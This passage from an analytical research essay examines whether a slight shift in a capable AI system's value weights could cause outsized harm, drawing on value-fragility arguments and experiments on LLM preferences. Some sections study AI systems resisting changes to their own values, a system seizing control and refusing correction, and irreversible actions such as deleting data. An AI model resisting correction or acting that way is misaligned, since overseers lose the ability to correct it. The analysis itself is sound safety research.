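None of these experiments applies a small shift in weights to language models of different capability. Pan and colleagues varied capability, but they used simple agents and misweightings of unknown size. Lu and colleagues varied the weights in large steps on a single model, as did Jiang and colleagues. Xu made what may have been a small change to a large model, but did not repeat it on a smaller one. These experiments therefore do not directly test the claim that a slight reprioritization matters more in a more capable language model.

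Such a test would need pairs of models that differ only in a small shift, say from 0.49 to 0.51, at several model sizes. It would also need repeated runs with identical weights because, judging by the figures from Lu and colleagues, chance could easily hide a small effect. The test would have to cover many starting weights, too. Most small shifts don't cross a point where the model's best choice changes, so a single pair of models that behaved alike would prove little.

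A version of the experiment that takes less compute uses best-of-N sampling instead of training. Two reward models score the N drafts, and researchers change the weights in small steps, recording which draft has the highest weighted sum at each step. They could then raise N and repeat this with larger models. If the theory is right, a larger N should not make every small weight change have a larger effect. Its effect on the size of the jumps between selected drafts should depend on whether the extra drafts score fairly well on both rewards or very well on only one.

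## The argument for outsized consequences, premise by premise

No one has run such a test yet, so the case for worrying about small shifts in capable systems rests on argument. That argument grew out of *value fragility*, an older claim about AI and human values.

### Value fragility

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values in detail. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It spends the rest of time replaying a single highly optimized experience. Another mind wants the feeling of making discoveries but doesn't care whether it makes any. Yudkowsky added that more than one such loss, though not every one, would ruin the future by itself.

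All these examples remove a value. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* cites the researcher Katja Grace's observation that these are quite specific kinds of slight difference. A mind that still wanted novelty, but slightly less than people do, might replay each experience a few more times before moving on.

Fragility is a kind of sensitivity, so a claim about it must specify how the values change and what sort of system acts on them. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives an extreme case in which putting a minus sign in front of a description of human values changes about one bit, but a strong optimizer would then produce the worst possible outcome. This small edit to the text reverses the sign of every weight. Moving one weight from 0.49 to 0.51 is a different kind of change, and a system can be fragile to one and robust to the other.

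Carlsmith offers a more general definition that doesn't mention humans. Value is fragile if a future optimized intensely for one value system is quite low in value according to a slightly different one. The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument for fragility is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Once a strong optimizer moves beyond the familiar options on which two objectives agree, the best option according to one may be no better than a random option according to the other.

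Carlsmith notes that this argument needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. It never breaks down completely between two weighted sums of the same values if the weights are positive and no amounts are negative. The option that scores highest under one set of weights is still on the Pareto frontier and still gets a guaranteed fraction of the best possible score under the other set, whereas neither is guaranteed for a random arrangement of matter.

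Carlsmith also points out that, if nothing limits this reasoning, it applies to other people and to your future self. Other people's values differ slightly from yours, so their ideal futures would be worthless to you. Your own values might change slightly if you read a book or fell in love, so you could not trust your future self either, and would have to take control of the universe at once. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and would not be surprised if many people's ideal futures turned out to be very good by one another's standards. Hardly anyone regards it as a catastrophe when someone reads a book and comes to care a little more about wildlife.

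### The five premises

An argument that a minor reprioritization in a capable AI system would have outsized consequences needs roughly these premises:

1. The system chooses more or less as if it maximized a weighted sum of its values.
2. Its weights shift slightly after deployment.
3. At that moment the system faces a near-tie, or its frontier is so flat that a small shift moves it a long way.
4. Because the system is so capable, its alternatives differ greatly in what people care about.
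5. Nobody corrects the change in time.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows. The 100-hour example shows that the first three can hold together, and that the people can lose 89 percent of what they want as a result. It is harder to establish how likely the premises are to hold in a real system.

### Whether AI systems trade values at steady rates

The best-known evidence that language models have something like value weights comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They gave each outcome a *utility*, a number for how highly a model rates it, and checked how well these numbers predicted the model's other choices. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, less than 1 percent of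 the sampled cases were circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated exchange rates by varying the quantities on offer. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly.

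In the curves behind these rates, the utility of N units of a good rose roughly with the logarithm of N. With logarithmic values, as in the resource examples, a slight change in weight would move only a small share of what a system has to divide. So the main evidence for steady trade-offs is also evidence that the trade-offs would change gradually rather than flip, though only weak evidence, because the models just stated which of two outcomes they preferred and never had to divide anything.

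Other tests cast doubt on that steadiness. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 ladders of seven statements, each more worth choosing than the one below it. They had models compare every statement on a ladder with 30 outside statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers a low step to some outside statement should also prefer all the higher steps to it. But across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 percent of the comparisons were consistent with the order of the whole ladder. The models chose the higher of two steps on the same ladder 97 percent of the time, so they were not confused about the order.

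The test is strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure, and the preferences did mostly rise with the steps. Still, larger models did not reliably do better. From smallest to largest, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25, 54 and 41 percent without written reasoning, and 58, 74 and 59 percent with it. Reasoning raised all three scores, but it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5.

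Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a given person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. The difference between two of these prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other, but the models' answers were often far from consistent. An agent needs such judgments about someone else's preferences when it shops for a user. Mikaelson and Shiller (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models trade-offs involving their own shutdown, deletion or loss of computing power. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, 5 showed meaningful coherence and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

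Even consistent preferences may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that utilities predicted about 94 percent of held-out choices in seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them what a sponsor would fund if their text won. Judges who did not know about the sponsor compared the texts. Texts written for an outcome the model had ranked high beat texts written for one it had ranked low only 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

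The models could have done better work. Urging them to try hard produced the winning text 77 percent of the time, and calling a model "world-class" rather than "skilled" did so 61 percent of the time. The models also wrote worse texts when the sponsor planned to spend the money on something harmful. So for these tasks, a small shift in a model's stated preferences would probably not affect its work, but a small change in its instructions or role might affect it a lot.

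### Noise, rules and roles

A system that chooses erratically cannot switch cleanly from one option to another. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided language models' errors into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, the tendency to answer differently on each attempt. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, that share fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

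RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of a model's error due to variance is weak evidence about its goals. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would count as highly incoherent even though it hardly ever errs, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. Someone replying for the paper's team conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. RobertM's objection seems right, because the experiments measure whether a model repeats its mistakes, and a system could repeat few of them and still trade off its values against each other at a steady rate.

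Noise also gives only limited protection. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. Suppose the research system, at an optimization strength of k = 10, picks results 45 percent of the time at a weight of 0.49 and 55 percent at 0.51. If its operators ask it 101 times and follow the majority, they choose results 16 percent of the time before the shift and 84 percent after. Hägele and colleagues also expect the error from a badly specified training objective to become dominant as models grow more capable, because the other errors shrink. Wrong value weights in a reward are an error of this kind.

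A system might also decide without weighing outcomes. Carlsmith argues that developers should aim for AI systems that follow instructions safely, and that such systems would check whether each action complies, much as an honest person checks whether a statement would be a lie. An honest person doesn't lie now even to prevent five lies later, so no fixed score for the number of lies told describes the behaviour. If the research system has a rule to spend at least half its time on checks, moving its weight on results from 0.49 to 0.51 cuts its checking from 100 hours to 50, and no further.

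Some theorists hold that powerful systems will abandon such rules, because an agent without consistent preferences can end up paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. Carlsmith doubts that this pressure is strong, and adds that an agent can be consistent at each moment even if its aims change over time. But Carlsmith accepts that people will want some systems to pursue long-term results, and that such a system may look for plans that satisfy the letter of a rule. It would then be weighing outcomes again when it chose among the plans the rules permit.

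The argument requires only that the system's choice in the decision at hand follow from a weighted comparison, not that the system be fully coherent. Inconsistent rates of exchange make the effect of a shift harder to predict without making the system safe, since the same shift may change the system's choice under one wording of a question but not another.

### Whether a capable system would let its weights shift

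Further training, accumulated memory and reflection could all change a system's value weights. A capable system might try to prevent this, because if its aims change, it will do less to achieve its present ones.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for signs of this attitude by measuring how highly a model rated futures in which the model's preference between two things had reversed. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. The researchers note that this does not show models actively resisting changes to their values. Zhou and Ackerman's results are another reason for caution, because a model's stated dislike may not affect what it does.

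At a near-tie, a maximizer also has little reason to resist a flip, because it loses so little by its old weights. The research system would give up at most 3.9 of its 100 hours to prevent the flip from all checks to all results. If the people in the laboratory weight checks at 0.9, they would give up 89 hours to prevent it. This fits the measure that Mazeika and colleagues used, in which reversing a preference between two nearly equal outcomes has almost no severity.

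Small losses can still add up. If the system expects to carry out 1,000 such projects, it would lose the equivalent of 3,900 hours, which may justify a safeguard that takes little time. Repeated shifts matter more. Suppose returns diminish as square roots and the weight on results rises from 0.50 to 0.90 in twenty steps of 0.02. Each step loses at most 0.08 percent of the value as measured by the weights the system held just before it, but the whole series loses 22 percent as measured by the original weights. A system that judged each change separately would accept all of them, while one that looked ahead would have a reason to object to the first.

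The weak motive also helps anyone who wants to reverse a shift. When the weight on results is 0.51, the system loses only 4 percent by its new weights if people restore the old ones. As long as its only options are all checks and all results, it loses no more if they set the weight on results to 0.1. So a near-tie makes both the shift and its correction easier. That is less true of a system that foresees other options, because the weights people set would lead it to choices that it now considers bad.

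### How common near-ties are

If a decision's border is equally likely to lie at any weight, a shift of 0.02 has a 2 percent chance of flipping the decision. But an AI system in wide use makes a very large number of decisions. Among 100 decisions with independent borders, the chance that at least one flips is 87 percent. Among a million, about 20,000 flip.

This doesn't make a large effect likely, because only 2 percent of the decisions flip and most decisions are minor. The effect depends more on whether the decisions share a border and how unequal they are in importance. The table compares three arrangements of 1,000 decisions after a shift of 0.02.

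| Arrangement | Average share of importance that flips | Chance that at least half of it flips |
|---|---|---|
| Independent borders, equal importance | 2% | practically zero |
| One border for all decisions | 2% | 2% |
| Independent borders, one decision has half the importance | 2% | 2% |

The average is the same in every row. In the first row, the system's overall behaviour changes smoothly, even though each decision is all or nothing. In the other two, there is little or no effect 98 percent of the time and a large effect the other 2 percent.

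Copies of one model are closer to the second row, because they have the same weights and may face the same kind of choice. Using many different systems would help. If 100 systems have weights spread evenly from 0.40 to 0.60 and all shift upward by 0.02, only ten cross a border at 0.50. Carlsmith reports a common intuition that value is less fragile when many agents with different values share power, but has not found a strong argument for it. This example provides one, but only for small shifts, and it doesn't show that people would like what the agents do. The protection may shrink over time, since Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' utilities become more alike as the models grow more capable.

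It is hard to measure how often real systems face near-ties, because a sharp chooser can look decisive even when the margin is narrow. Under the exponential rule, a lead of 0.02 at k = 1000 makes the choice as close to certain as a lead of 2 at k = 10. The firmer stated preferences of larger models therefore don't show that margins are wide, and neither does Ajayi and colleagues' finding that models tended to choose the same option nearly every time.

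A better method is to raise the stakes on one side until the choice switches. Mikaelson and Shiller varied the stakes this way and found a switching point within the range they tested for 15 of the 48 combinations. A similar test that started from the situations a system normally encounters would show how close its choices usually are to switching.

Other parties can also create near-ties on purpose. A seller who knows the least an AI purchasing agent will accept has a reason to offer barely more than that, so the agent could regularly face near-ties.

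### How far apart the alternatives are for people

A flip between two outcomes that people like equally does no harm. Greater capability can widen the gap between the alternatives, but it can also produce a plan that serves several values at once, as the combined plan did for the research system.

Carlsmith lists several kinds of values to which fragility may not apply, including satiable ones. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be perfectly happy in a universe that another agent had filled with them, although the second agent would not be happy in a universe with only one. If people want a modest amount of something, and every alternative on the system's frontier supplies it, they lose little when the system flips between those alternatives.

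Another is concern for how things go by other people's values, which Carlsmith calls niceness. Suppose the research system adds to its own score c times the score that the laboratory's people would give, with their weights of 0.1 on results and 0.9 on checks. The lead of all checks over all results is then

(1 − 2w) + 0.8c,

where w is the system's weight on results. At w = 0.51, any c above 0.025 keeps the system checking, so a slight concern for the people prevents this flip. But it only moves the border, to w = 0.5 + 0.4c. A system that starts just below the new border can still flip, and the people then lose as much as before.

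Carlsmith adds that an agent's niceness has to be strong enough to affect what it does, given everything else it wants. Someone may wish every ant well and never act on it. The agent also has to know how to help, and to do so without bringing in its own idea of what would be good for the other party.

Values that focus on avoiding bad outcomes are another exception. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering has little reason to object to a universe full of paperclips or rocks, because neither contains any suffering.

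The earlier guarantee for weighted sums does not cover mixed values, in which some amounts count against the total. If every 100 units of happiness bring one unit of suffering, someone who counts suffering 99 times as heavily as happiness gains one unit of net value from each such bundle and wants as many bundles as possible. For someone who counts suffering 101 times as heavily, each bundle loses one unit, and the best universe is an empty one. A 2 percent change in the weight on suffering therefore replaces the fullest universe with an empty one, which by the first person's standard loses all the net value.

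It is unclear how strongly a system must optimize before such gaps appear. Carlsmith compares an AI that is truly helpful, harmless and honest with one whose ideas of those three traits are slightly off. The two might behave almost identically in everyday work. Comparing human values with paperclips is misleading here, because they differ greatly and so diverge even under mild optimization.

### Whether people would correct the change in time

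People get a warning from a gradual change, but not from a flip before it happens. Suppose people weight results at 0.4 and checks at 0.6. The system starts with the same weights, but its weight on results then rises by 0.02 each week.

With constant returns, the system spends all its time on checks while the weight stays below 0.50. In the sixth week, when the weight reaches 0.52, it spends all its time on results, and the people's score falls by a third. With square-root returns, it moves about four more hours from checks to results each week. By the sixth week it has moved 23 hours, and the people's score has fallen by 2.8 percent. They could have noticed the trend by then, whereas with constant returns the system's behaviour showed no trend before it switched.

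But a flip is easy to see afterwards. If people restore the old weights after one week, they lose a third of a week's value, or 0.6 percent of a year's. A slow drift may go unnoticed for longer. If it stops at a weight of 0.48, after moving 15 hours, they lose 1.2 percent of each week's value from then on, which over a full year is nearly twice the loss from the flip. OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days fits this pattern, since the change was obvious once the public had the model.

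Noticing quickly helps only if people can undo what the system has done. Hägele and colleagues point out that actions in the real world are often irreversible. If the research system deletes the raw data during its one week without checks, people will not be able to find the errors even after restoring its weights. For systems that take such actions, people would have to find the near-tie in advance, by reading the weights or by testing how the system chooses when the stakes change.

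The extreme case is a system that has taken control and no longer accepts correction. Its values would have to be right from the start, and any later shift would be permanent. Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong long-term goals would then lead to a nearly worthless world, and concludes that developers should not build such systems. A system that follows instructions and permits its own shutdown can have more flaws in its motives and still be safe. It only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and developers can limit its options in those situations. Carlsmith still thinks that if systems are smarter than humans and have strange motives, relying on them to turn down opportunities for power is extremely dangerous.

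### Which premises carry the conclusion

The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth premises, which must hold for the same decision. The two options must be nearly equal by the system's weights but far apart by the people's. This is possible only if the two sets of weights already differed substantially before the shift, or if the outcomes differ so much that even a small fraction of the difference is large. If the people in the laboratory had shared the system's old weights, they would have lost 4 percent from the flip instead of 89 percent.

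A minor shift in weights therefore rarely causes a large loss by itself, but it can turn an old, hidden disagreement into a large loss. Other small changes can do the same. For example, at a weight of 0.49, a 5 percent rise in the output of results is enough to make the research system drop its checks. Freezing a system's weights would prevent reprioritization but would not remove this danger.

The shift matters less if the system is a poor maximizer, but the people may be no better off. At k = 10, moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers their average score from 0.54 to 0.46, a tenth of the drop under a perfect maximizer. However, their score before the shift is only 0.54, compared with 0.9 under the perfect maximizer.

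If people can correct the change, the loss lasts only until they do. Its size then depends on how much the system can do in the meantime, and greater capability may matter most here. If a system completes one project a week, its users lose a week's checks, but a system that runs thousands of projects at once and publishes each result immediately could cause the same loss thousands of times before anyone looked.
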